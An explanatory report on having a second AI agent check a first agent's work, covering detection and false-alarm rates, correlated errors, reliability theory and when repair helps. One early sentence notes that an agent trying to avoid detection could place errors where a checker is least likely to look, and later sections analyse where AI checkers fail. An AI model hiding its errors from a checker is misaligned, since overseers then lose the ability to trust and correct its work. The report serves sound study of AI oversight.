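# Using a second AI agent to catch a first agent's errors: independence, detection rates and repair

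## What it means for one AI agent to check another

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a series of steps and software tools to carry them out. The International AI Safety Report similarly defines agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to complete real tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A person decides what to do with the text a chatbot returns, but an agent can edit a file, send an email or make a payment itself. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* explains that this changes the risk, because an agent's action can lose money or disrupt a critical process before anyone has looked at it.

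AI agents make mistakes, and they now produce more work than people have time to read. One common response is to have a second agent check the first one's work. In this report, the worker is the agent that does the task, and the checker is the agent that inspects the worker's output or actions. The checker either accepts the work or flags it, and a flag may stop an action, send the work back or bring in a person. Whether this improves the final result depends on how many of the worker's mistakes the checker catches, how often it flags work that was fine, and what happens after a flag.

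The errors considered here are mistakes the worker does not try to hide, such as misreading a document, losing track of a requirement or getting arithmetic wrong. An agent that tries to avoid detection is harder to check, since it can put its errors where the checker is least likely to find them.

Most of the public figures on AI checkers come from software. Programmers propose changes to shared code as pull requests, which a project reviews and then merges or rejects. In September 2026 more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, a code-hosting site, began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). At Anthropic, the team behind the coding agent Claude Code lets Claude write about 90% of its code and has machines do most of the reading too. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains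 that a second agent typically reads a change before a pull request exists, more agents search it for bugs afterwards, and a classifier decides whether no person, one person or two must approve it. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its own maintainers, as InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports. Most organizations keep people more involved. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, while 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. (CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.) Counts of actual reviews are lower. In March 2026 GitHub's *60 million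 Copilot code reviews and counting* reported that its own AI reviewer, Copilot, did more than one in five of all code reviews on the site. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found an AI review on 8.8% of 2.83 million agent-written pull requests. Their count is a minimum because it misses AI reviews without a recognizable signature, and their data stop in April 2026.

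### Ways to attach a checker

An AI agent might read suppliers' invoices and enter the amount due into a company's accounts. The easiest way to check its work is to ask it, in the same conversation, to review what it just did. The problem is that the conversation still contains the reasoning behind any mistake, such as the agent's argument for treating a subtotal as the total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises against this arrangement outright, on the grounds that a model is lenient with its own output.

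A fresh copy of the same model, started in a new conversation with only the invoice and the entry, does not see that argument. The Claude Code team uses this setup before a pull request exists. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's internal tests on generating structured files, a separate grader that compared Claude's work with a rubric raised task success by up to 10 points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. But a fresh copy has the same training as the worker, so if the model tends to misread a certain invoice layout, both copies are liable to misread it.

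A different model changes the training too, at least in part. How much that helps depends on the error correlation, meaning how much more often the two agents err on the same cases than independent agents would. In AI systems built to do scientific research, however, the reviewing agent usually comes from the same model family as the system it reviews, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. On GitHub, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted 208,145 agent-written pull requests reviewed by the same product that wrote them and 45,269 reviewed by a different product. The second figure may overstate how often a different model did the review, since two products can run on the same model.

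What the checker receives and what it may change also matter. Slides from a UT Austin lecture compare several arrangements, including a different model that gets the worker's full transcript and is asked whether it agrees, a different model that gets only the change and the current code, and a reviewer that may repair whatever it dislikes. A reviewer with the full transcript reads the worker's case before forming its own view, which loses some of the benefit of a fresh start. If a reviewer silently rewrites the work, its own edits reach the user unchecked. The protocol in the slides gives the reviewer read-only access and lets only the worker write.

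All of these checkers can work by reading alone. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI evaluators, contrasts a judge that scores only the material it receives with an evaluator that carries out checks of its own first and uses the results in its verdict. For code, such a check usually means running the program. Osmani recommends three sorts of test for this:

- An end-to-end test drives the whole product as a user would, for instance from putting an item in a cart to the confirmation page.
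- A property test states something that must always hold, such as "an account balance never goes below zero", and generates thousands of inputs to try to break it.
- A differential test feeds the same inputs to an old system and its replacement and compares what comes out.

OpenAI found that giving its code reviewer access to the whole repository and the ability to run code helped it catch more real problems and lowered its share of false alarms. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that goes further. It extracts the claims implicit in finished work, turns them into conditions the work must meet, tests those conditions by running procedures, and reviews the evidence. On 445 records of agents doing command-line tasks, the system was more accurate than the strongest model-as-verifier method it was compared with. In one case, it saved a runnable counterexample to a solution that the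 benchmark had rewarded.

Where a test is available, its result is preferable mainly because a persuasive explanation can't change it. But the result is only as reliable as the test. Osmani notes that code can pass its unit tests (small tests of single parts) while the feature is still broken, because neither the agent nor the test captured the full task. If the worker writes the tests, it can write its own misunderstanding into them.

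A checker can also judge an action before it happens. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a restricted area of the computer. When it needs to act outside that area, a separate reviewer agent can decide whether to allow it, in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer approves or denies the action and gives its reasons. After a denial, Codex must find a safer route or stop and ask the user.

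### Inspecting the work or doing it again

People use "checking" for two methods that fail in different ways. A checker for the invoice worker could look at the invoice and the entered amount together and judge whether they match. Or it could read the invoice without seeing the entry, work out the amount itself, and compare the two.

Inspection can take little compute, since confirming an answer is often easier than finding one, and the checker can point to the exact line that looks wrong. Inspection also works where many different outputs would be acceptable, as with a report or a program. But the checker starts from the worker's answer, so it may accept a wrong answer that looks plausible.

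Solving the task again avoids that influence, but it requires a second full run and answers that a program can compare. If the two amounts differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. It produces a false alarm whenever the second solver errs on an invoice that the worker read correctly. Two wrong amounts still raise an alarm if they differ, so an error gets through only when both agents arrive at the same wrong figure. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so whenever both agents err, they also agree.

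Whether the second agent solves the task again or inspects the first agent's answer, it raises no alarm when the two agree. A shared error is a case that both agents get wrong, so that no alarm is raised. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, stress that agreement between two models looks the same whether both are right or both have made the same mistake. In their experiments, two models judge the same fixed claims, which is closer to solving again than to inspection. They warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another has written.

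### The rates that describe a checker

Suppose the worker processes 1,000 invoices and gets 200 amounts wrong. Its worker error rate, *e*, is 0.2. The checker flags 60% of the wrong entries, so its detection rate, *d*, is 0.6. It also flags 10% of the correct ones, which makes its false alarm rate, *f*, 0.1. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Wrong entries | Correct entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
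| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Passed | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The checker catches 120 errors and misses 80. It also wrongly flags 80 correct entries. These are only 10% of the correct entries, but they make up 40% of all flags because correct entries far outnumber errors. Of the 800 entries the checker passes, 80 are wrong, so a company that accepted those entries would still have an error rate of 10%, half the original rate.

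Researchers often report recall and precision instead. Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 120 out of 200. Both happen to be 60% in this example, but precision would change with a better or worse worker even if the checker stayed the same. When OpenAI deployed its code reviewer, it gave up some recall for higher precision, reasoning that people bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. Partnership on AI similarly warns that a badly calibrated monitor that checks agents as they act can overwhelm its users or miss critical failures, and that it may add costs comparable to the agent's own.

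A checker's alarm rate alone is weak evidence of how well it catches errors. According to OpenAI, the reviewer agent in Codex approves around 99% of the actions that reach it. If 1% of those actions were harmful, it might have stopped all of them, but if 2% were, it let through at least half. To tell these cases apart, someone has to determine independently which actions were harmful.

A flagged entry still has to be repaired. The repair rate, *r*, is the share of correctly flagged errors that end up fixed. The damage rate, *h*, is the share of wrongly flagged correct outputs that the attempted repair breaks. If *r* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.25, 60 of the 120 errors caught get fixed, and 20 of the 80 correct entries that were wrongly flagged become wrong. The company ends with 200 − 60 + 20 = 160 wrong entries, so a checker that caught 60% of the errors has reduced their number by only a fifth.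 If the worker's initial error rate had been below what is known as the break-even error rate, the same process would have added more errors than it removed.

### From an error to its repair

The repair rate packs several events into one number. Suppose an invoice asks for $4,500, the worker enters $5,400, and the company pays. Six things then have to happen:

1. Something notices that the entry is wrong.
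2. Someone, or some agent, locates where the error came in: the worker swapped two digits when it read the invoice, and the payment system did nothing wrong. This step is localization.
3. The worker, or whoever is responsible, acts on the warning. Whether a correct warning changes what happens next is called uptake.
4. The correction puts the right amount in the accounts.
5. Somebody undoes the effects elsewhere, by recovering the $900 and correcting any report that used the wrong figure.
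6. A further check confirms that the new entry is right and that the repair broke nothing else.

Every step after the first is remediation. Each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed, and tools for coding agents show how.

A check can detect an error without showing where it is. Osmani compares a unit test that reports only a timeout after 30 seconds with an end-to-end test that shows the payment form failing to load and the order button staying disabled. Both tests detect the fault, but only the end-to-end test gives an agent a place to start.

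Even a precise warning can go unused. The review service described in Anthropic's *Code Review* attaches its findings to particular lines of code but does not fix them. Replying to a comment does not make Claude change anything, so someone has to fix the code and upload the new version. GitHub tracks whether issues flagged by its own reviewer are resolved before the change is merged, which comes closer to measuring uptake than counting comments would. This is less of a problem for Codex's reviewer agent because an action it denies does not run, although the worker agent still chooses what to try instead.

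Even a perfect fix may not undo an error's effects. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent communications as irreversible, and argues for stronger real-time controls on such actions. Code changes are easier to undo. Wang describes how the Claude Code team puts new features behind switches so it can turn them off quickly, and reverts broken versions. But restoring the old code does not undo a message that the faulty version has already sent.

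A repair needs rechecking because it can introduce new errors and because its surroundings may have changed in the meantime. The Claude Code team reruns its automated checks on the latest version of the code just before merging. If a project has set Anthropic's review service to run on each upload, the service closes a finding once the next run no longer detects the problem. A closed finding is weaker evidence of a good repair than it looks if the same checker did both the first check and the recheck, because whatever led it to pass 80 wrong invoice entries the first time can also lead it to pass a bad repair.

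## Theory: why the checker must fail in different places

When a recheck passes a bad repair, two agents have been wrong about the same thing. How often this happens depends on how often each agent errs and on whether their errors fall on the same cases. Engineers worked out much of the mathematics in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system votes on their outputs. The method dates from 1978 and stayed mostly within safety-critical engineering, largely because of its cost, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Programmers have begun to experiment with it again now that language models make extra versions cheap.

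### How often two agents err together

Suppose two agents answer the same yes-or-no questions. The first gets a share p₁ of them wrong, and the second a share p₂. Let E₁ equal 1 when the first agent is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define E₂ the same way for the second. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both are wrong, so its average across the questions is the rate of shared error, *s*.

The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is s − p₁p₂. The error correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a variable that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use:

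s = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The rest is what correlation adds, or removes if ρ is negative.

Whatever the correlation, the two error rates confine *s* to a range. Two agents can't be wrong together more often than the better one is wrong at all. And if their error rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable. These are the Fréchet limits:

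max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ s ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Even when both agents' error rates are known exactly, the number of errors that get through can vary widely. Gorbett and colleagues take error rates of 10% for the first agent and 5% for the second, which mean 100 and 50 errors on 1,000 questions. If the errors are independent, the agents have about 5 in common, a shared error rate of 0.5%. If all of the second agent's errors fall among the first's, they have 50 in common, or 5%, which is ten times as many.

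The number of errors exposed also depends on which agent is the worker. If the agent that is right 90% of the time is the worker, the checker exposes 95 of its 100 errors under independence and 50 in the worst case. If the agent that is right 95% of the time is the worker, the checker exposes 45 of its 50 errors under independence and none in the worst case.

A correlation of 0.3 would put the shared error rate in this example at about 2.5%, five times the rate if the errors were independent. The correlation can reach 1 only when the two error rates are equal, and with the unequal rates here its maximum is 0.69. A measured correlation of 0.5 between two agents of unequal accuracy may therefore be most of the maximum possible.

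When there are more than two possible answers, *s* is only an upper limit on the errors that pass without an alarm, because the two agents may give different wrong answers.

### Detection depends on whose errors they are

The formula applies to a checker that solves the task again. A checker that inspects finished work produces no answer of its own, so it has no p₂. The relevant measure is its detection rate *d* on this worker's own errors. If the worker's error rate is *e*, the rate of undetected error is e(1 − d).

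Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show that *d* depends on the worker as well as the checker. They study systems in which one component does the work and another looks for failures. The worker determines what the checker sees, so a different worker given the same tasks would present the checker with different outputs. The checker's detection rate therefore can't be defined without specifying a worker, or at least a population of workers.

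Suppose an invoice checker catches 90% of arithmetic errors but only 20% of errors that come from misreading an unusual layout. The current worker makes 80 arithmetic errors and 20 layout errors in 1,000 invoices, and the checker catches 76 of the 100. The company then switches to a newer worker that makes only 10 arithmetic errors but 40 layout errors in the same number of invoices. The total number of errors has halved, but the checker catches only 17 of the 50. Its detection rate has dropped from 76% to 34% although the checker hasn't changed, and 33 wrong entries now reach the accounts instead of 24.

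According to Popov and Strigini, improving one component is sure to help the whole system only if the change corrects some cases without breaking any that used to be right. A fix that removes a fault the checker would have caught but introduces one it can't detect makes the system worse.

The same reasoning limits what a tester can learn from planted errors, which are convenient because the tester knows where they all are. Testing the invoice checker by changing the arithmetic in correct entries would give a detection rate of about 90%, but the checker catches only 76% of one worker's real errors and 34% of the other's. Popov and Strigini examine the equivalent practice in software, where engineers inject faults into several products and rank them by how well they cope. They see no reason in principle why the best product could not end up with the worst set of injected faults. In a new setting,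 the detection rate could take any value from 0 to 1.

They accept that planting errors works in some cases. Engineers who want to know how a computer copes with cosmic rays can expose it to stronger radiation of the same kind, which produces more faults per hour without obviously changing what the faults are like. No one has a comparable way to increase a language model's errors, so a rate measured with planted errors needs a separate argument that they resemble the real ones.

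### Some tasks are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why two teams that never speak to each other will still generally make related mistakes.

Suppose nine tenths of tasks are easy and one tenth are hard. Each of two agents errs on 2% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group. Each agent's overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. If their errors were independent across all tasks, both agents would err on 6.8% × 6.8% = 0.46% of tasks. They actually both err on 0.9 × (2%)² + 0.1 × (50%)² = 2.5% of tasks, more than five times as many.

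This happens because an error by the worker is evidence that the task is hard. Once the worker has erred, the chance that the task was hard rises from 10% to about 74%, and the second agent errs on half of hard tasks. It therefore misses 37% of the worker's errors, far more than its overall error rate of 6.8% would suggest. The correlation between the two agents' errors is about 0.33, even though the agents have nothing in common except the tasks.

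Eckhardt and Lee state the result for a population of programs that different teams could write to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

s = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Separately written programs fail independently on average only if every input is equally hard, because the variance in difficulty is zero only in that case. Eckhardt and Lee consider this unlikely in most applications. Low failure rates do not make the programs' failures more independent, because independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs.

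In one of their examples, all programs handle about 99% of inputs correctly, and even on the worst inputs only one program in ten fails. The average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. To get a majority vote below one failure in a billion, a designer who assumed independence would order five versions but would actually need seventeen. On inputs where more than half of the programs fail, adding voters makes the result worse, so a larger panel of checkers can also do worse on such inputs.

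These are averages over many possible pairs. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs, so a given pair has to be measured.

When tasks vary in difficulty, detection rates measured by category should be weighted by the number of errors the worker makes in each category, not by the number of tasks. In the example, an agent that solves the tasks again catches 98% of the worker's errors on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones. Weighting those figures by the number of tasks gives 93%, but the true detection rate is 63%, because most of the worker's errors come from the hard tenth of tasks. Popov and Strigini warn against weighting by the number of tasks.

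*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) compares this model with a similar one for identical hardware, such as two pumps of the same design in an emergency cooling system. A pump may start today and fail tomorrow under the same conditions, whereas a program with a given fault fails on the same input every time. A language model is more like the pump, since it can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If the model had the same chance of error on every task, a fresh copy of the worker that did the task again would be an independent checker. If the model always failed on certain tasks and never on others, the copy would catch nothing. Real models presumably fall somewhere between these extremes.

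### Methods that fail on different tasks

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the teams differ only by accident. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if they are made to work differently, for instance with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

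s = p_A · p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The earlier example shows how much it matters which tasks each agent finds hard. Each agent again errs half the time on its own hard tenth of the tasks and 2% of the time on the rest, so its overall error rate is 6.8% whichever tasks are in that tenth.

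| Share of each agent's hard tasks that are also hard for the other | Shared error rate | Worker's errors that the other agent exposes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5% | 63% |
| Half | 1.4% | 80% |
| One tenth (chance overlap) | 0.46% | 93% |
| None | 0.23% | 97% |

If the two agents find different tasks hard instead of the same ones, their shared error rate falls by a factor of eleven, even though neither agent gets better. But if even half of the hard tasks coincide, the shared error rate is still three times what it would be if their errors were independent.

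In theory, two programs can fail together less often than chance would predict, but Littlewood thinks the negative covariance this requires is unlikely in practice. Other things being equal, two programs developed by different methods do at least as well as two developed by the same method.

Some differences between worker and checker seem more promising than others. Littlewood mentions manufacturers who test the same component under different stresses, so that the survivors have different weaknesses. Nuclear plants use protection systems that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. For the invoice worker, the equivalent would be a checker that compares the entry with the purchase order, since a confusing invoice layout can't mislead an agent that never reads the invoice. Having a second model read the same invoice is a smaller change, and how much it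 helps has to be measured.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The theory doesn't establish how often real programs fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this directly in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object, a task that came from an aerospace company. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of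 a program that had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% level.

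The faults that programs had in common turned up at both universities, so a shared background does not explain the overlap well. Some were misunderstandings that many people might have. A program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases at limited precision.

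However, programs that share a misunderstanding can still fail mostly on different cases. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. Conversely, a later paper by Knight and Leveson, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, reports that many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs. Comparing two agents' mistakes by type can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often they err on the same case.

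About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that this is because some parts of a problem are harder, or because debugging removes the unusual slips and leaves the common misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, the errors that remain after an AI worker tests its own output would be the ones another agent is also likely to miss. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a related trade-off, in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

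The experiment caused a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at UCLA had developed N-version programming, and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process. They argued that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the project was too small, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

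Knight and Leveson replied that a count of identical faults can't settle a question about joint failures, and that they could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. Their programs had also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that published failure rates. Their strongest evidence was a replication. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, collected the same sort of data from 20 programs written at four universities and also rejected independence. The disagreement did not end there: Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still described the correlation of faults as a debatable topic. (Lyu was among the original critics.)

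Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. But they had tested only one application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and they wrote that their result did not mean that N-version programming doesn't work. Their own figures suggest that it works fairly well. The average program failed on 700 cases in a million, while a system of three programs that takes a majority vote failed on about 40. A designer who assumed independence and multiplied the failure rates would have expected roughly one.

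### A simple checker that may be perfect

Pairing a complex system with a much simpler backup avoids much of the trouble with shared difficulty. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software was faultless. The backup is hard-wired and does far less. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, observe that a system this simple might have no design faults, and ask what follows if an assessor can estimate the probability of that.

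Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen occasion, and let p_B be the probability that the simple system has any fault whatever. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about a faulty simple system, namely that it fails every time the complex one does. Both then fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect, so

probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

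The complex system's probability of failure can be multiplied by the probability that the simple system is imperfect, because whether the simple system is perfect doesn't depend on the case. A hard case can make the complex system more likely to fail, but it can't put a fault into a simple system that has none. If the complex system fails once in 1,000 occasions and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the probability that both fail on the same occasion is at most 1 in 100,000. Multiplying failure probabilities is wrong for two systems that both fail now and then, because a hard case makes both failures more likely.

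That leaves faults that affect both systems, such as a faulty shared sensor or a misunderstanding of what the plant needs. An assessor who sees the complex system fail in testing may start to wonder whether anyone understood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby reserve a probability C for such common causes, so the bound becomes roughly C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C. With the figures above, the total is 2 in 100,000. Cutting the chance that the simple system is imperfect from 1% to 0.01% would only reduce the total to about 1 in 100,000, because C would stay the same.

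The argument gives a reason to prefer small, mechanical checkers for AI work where they exist. To check a sorted list, a program only has to confirm that the items are in order and that they are the same items as before. This is easier to get right than the sorting, and the worker's difficulty with a list does not make the check more likely to fail. A proof checker, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, has the same advantage. A sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof, even if the worker is a very large model that errs often and unpredictably.

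A proof checker can't establish that the theorem is the one somebody wanted. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish perfection from having a valid proof of correctness because a proof is always relative to a specification, which may be flawed. If an AI worker translates a request into formal terms and then proves the result, any misreading in the translation belongs to C. So does any misreading carried into tests that the worker writes from its own understanding of the task.

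Most ordinary tests also check for only some kinds of error. Popov and Strigini call a checker "partial" if its specification leaves gaps. For example, a rule that the lines of an invoice must add up to the total will still pass an entry made out to the wrong supplier, even if the rule is programmed correctly. Its detection rate is the share of the worker's errors that break the rule, which could be most of them or hardly any.

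Calling any piece of software perfect is also a strong claim, so *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the approach to a component that is only "quasi-perfect". No one could make even that weaker claim about a language model checking another model's work, so the product bound can't be used there.

### Independence and accuracy

Full independence is not enough to make a good checker. A checker that tosses a coin over each entry is independent of any worker, but it catches only half of the errors and flags half of the correct entries. Independence is also not necessary, as the majority vote among Knight and Leveson's programs shows. Littlewood and Rushby add that Airbus flight-control systems built on diverse software had flown a vast number of hours with apparently no critical failure where diversity was used.

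The less independent of two checkers can therefore be the better choice. Suppose a worker errs on 10% of yes-or-no questions. One checker errs on 5%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the worker's. Another errs on 30%, with no correlation. By the formula, the first checker errs together with the worker on 2.5% of questions and the second on 3%, so the uncorrelated checker misses more errors. It also raises false alarms on 27% of questions, where it is wrong and the worker is right. It would need an error rate below about 25% to miss fewer errors than the correlated checker.

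Gorbett and colleagues likewise note that replacing a checker with a more diverse one may lower the correlation but raise the error rate. This can happen when the only models from a different developer are weaker than the worker. Correlation helps explain why a pair of agents does badly, but the figures to compare when choosing a checker are the share of this worker's errors that each candidate catches and the false alarms it raises.

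Those figures have to come from cases where someone knows the right answer. That is a serious obstacle for life-critical software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software requires. An agent that gets one invoice in five wrong is much easier to study. People who carefully recheck 1,000 of its invoices will find about 200 with errors, enough to see which ones a checker misses.

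## Theory: how good detection must be before checking helps

To decide whether to use a checker, a company needs to know which errors it misses, how often it flags correct work, and how the repairs change that work. Otherwise the company can't tell whether a round of checking and repair will introduce more errors than it removes.

### The net gain from one round

With worker error rate *e*, detection rate *d* and repair rate *r*, one round corrects e·d·r of all outputs. With false alarm rate *f* and damage rate *h*, it spoils (1 − e)·f·h. The share of correct outputs therefore changes by

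net gain = e·d·r − (1 − e)·f·h

Take a checker with d = 0.6 and f = 0.1, and repairs with r = 0.5 and h = 0.3. If the worker gets 200 of 1,000 invoices wrong, the round fixes 60 entries and breaks 24, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. If the worker gets only 50 wrong, the round fixes 15 and breaks about 28, a loss of about 1.4 points. The gain is zero at the break-even error rate:

e* = f·h / (d·r + f·h)

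In this example e* is 0.03 / 0.33, or about 9%.

For a set of outputs on which someone has measured all the rates, the formula is simple arithmetic. It assumes only that each output is either right or wrong and that unflagged outputs stay unchanged. Using it to predict results on new work also assumes that the rates will be the same there. The formula treats all errors as equally serious and ignores the resources that checking uses.

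Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) prove the same formula in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* and compare it with data. Their checker is a program that looks up a model's chemical claims in reference databases and gives the model the right value when a claim is wrong. The models got 22% of molecular formulas wrong, the checker caught 82% of those errors, and repair fixed 97% of the errors caught. From these figures, the formula predicts a remaining error rate of 4.5%, and the observed rate was 4%.

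Solving the formula for *d* gives the detection rate that a checker needs before it does any good:

d > (1 − e)·f·h / (e·r)

With f = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the requirement depends heavily on how often repairs break correct work:

| Worker error rate | Detection needed if repairs break 30% of wrongly flagged outputs | Detection needed if they break 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 4% |
| 10% | 54% | 9% |
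| 5% | impossible | 19% |
| 1% | impossible | 99% |

"Impossible" means that the round would do harm even if the checker caught every error.

We can also write the condition in terms of precision, the share of flags that are right. Acting on a flag helps on average only if precision exceeds h / (r + h), which is 37.5% in the example. The checker's precision is 60% when the worker errs on 20% of invoices and 24% when the worker errs on 5%. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) derives this version of the condition and shows that it is hard to meet when repairs rarely work. In its experiment, Llama-2-7B, an old and weak model, answered 1,319 school mathematics problems, and a detector flagged 540 answers with 87.6% precision. No tested way of using the flags improved accuracy significantly. A retry fixed only 12.3% of wrong answers, so even a perfect detector flagging 540 answers would have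 led to only about 66 corrections.

If the four rates stay the same, repeating the round moves the error rate closer to the break-even rate e* each time, whether it started above or below. A worker's error rate of 20% would fall to 16.4% and then 14.0%, while a rate of 5% would rise to 6.4% and then 7.3%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) found that the corresponding rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds for one small model. They might change with a different checker, since a checker that misses an error once is likely to miss it again.

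### Why a better worker can make the same checker harmful

As the worker improves, the checker has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to flag by mistake. Reitich (2026) expresses this as a ratio in *Correction and Corruption*. When the worker is right 75% of the time, there are three correct outputs for every wrong one, so checking helps only if the share of wrong outputs the process fixes is more than three times the share of correct outputs it breaks. When the worker is right 95% of the time, the ratio must be more than 19. The invoice checker fixes 30% of wrong entries and breaks 3% of correct ones, a ratio of ten, which is enough when the worker is right 75% of the time but not 95%.

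Reitich applies the same accounting to published results for GPT-4, which answered 191 of 200 mathematics problems correctly at first and 183 after reviewing its own answers. The review could have corrected at most nine wrong answers, and it must have changed at least eight correct answers to wrong ones.

Checking can only hurt a worker that makes no errors. In a small test by Polat and colleagues on 35 physical constants, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 gave every value correctly, and checking lowered their scores to 97.1% and 94.3%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but every answer that checking made wrong followed a false alarm. The cause was a reference value in the checker that followed an older convention, and correcting that value removed the harm.

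The analysis so far has assumed that the checker's rates are fixed, but they may get worse as the worker gets better. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check one another's mathematics, and all three identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest, more easily than errors by the other two. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini was less useful as a judge of database queries when a stronger model had written them. One possible reason is that a stronger model's errors are less often slips in calculation and more often mistakes in setting up the problem, which are harder to correct on a second look. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, compared with 22% of the errors of a stronger DeepSeek model.

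If the invoice checker's detection rate fell from 60% to 30% when the company upgraded its worker, the break-even error rate would rise from 9% to 17% while the worker's error rate was falling. However, these measurements come from older models. An upgrade could also push the break-even rate down if the worker carries out the repairs, because a better worker may fix more errors and break fewer correct outputs. A company that changes its worker needs to measure all the rates again.

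### Repairing less, and more precisely

The break-even rate also falls if repairs do less damage. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) study this in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, using questions about company accounts. A typical error is to attach a real figure from the accounts to the wrong year or heading. A generic check either confirms that the figure appears in the source and misses the error, or rewrites the answer and damages a part that was right.

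They score each answer by the facts it must state correctly. The miss rate *m* is the share of those facts that the draft omits or gets wrong, so it plays the part of *e*. Their symbols *f* and *d* differ from the ones above. Their *f* is the share of missed facts that checking and repair recover (d·r above), and their *d* is the share of correct facts that the process damages (f·h above). Their rule for when repair is worthwhile,

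m ≥ d / (f + d)

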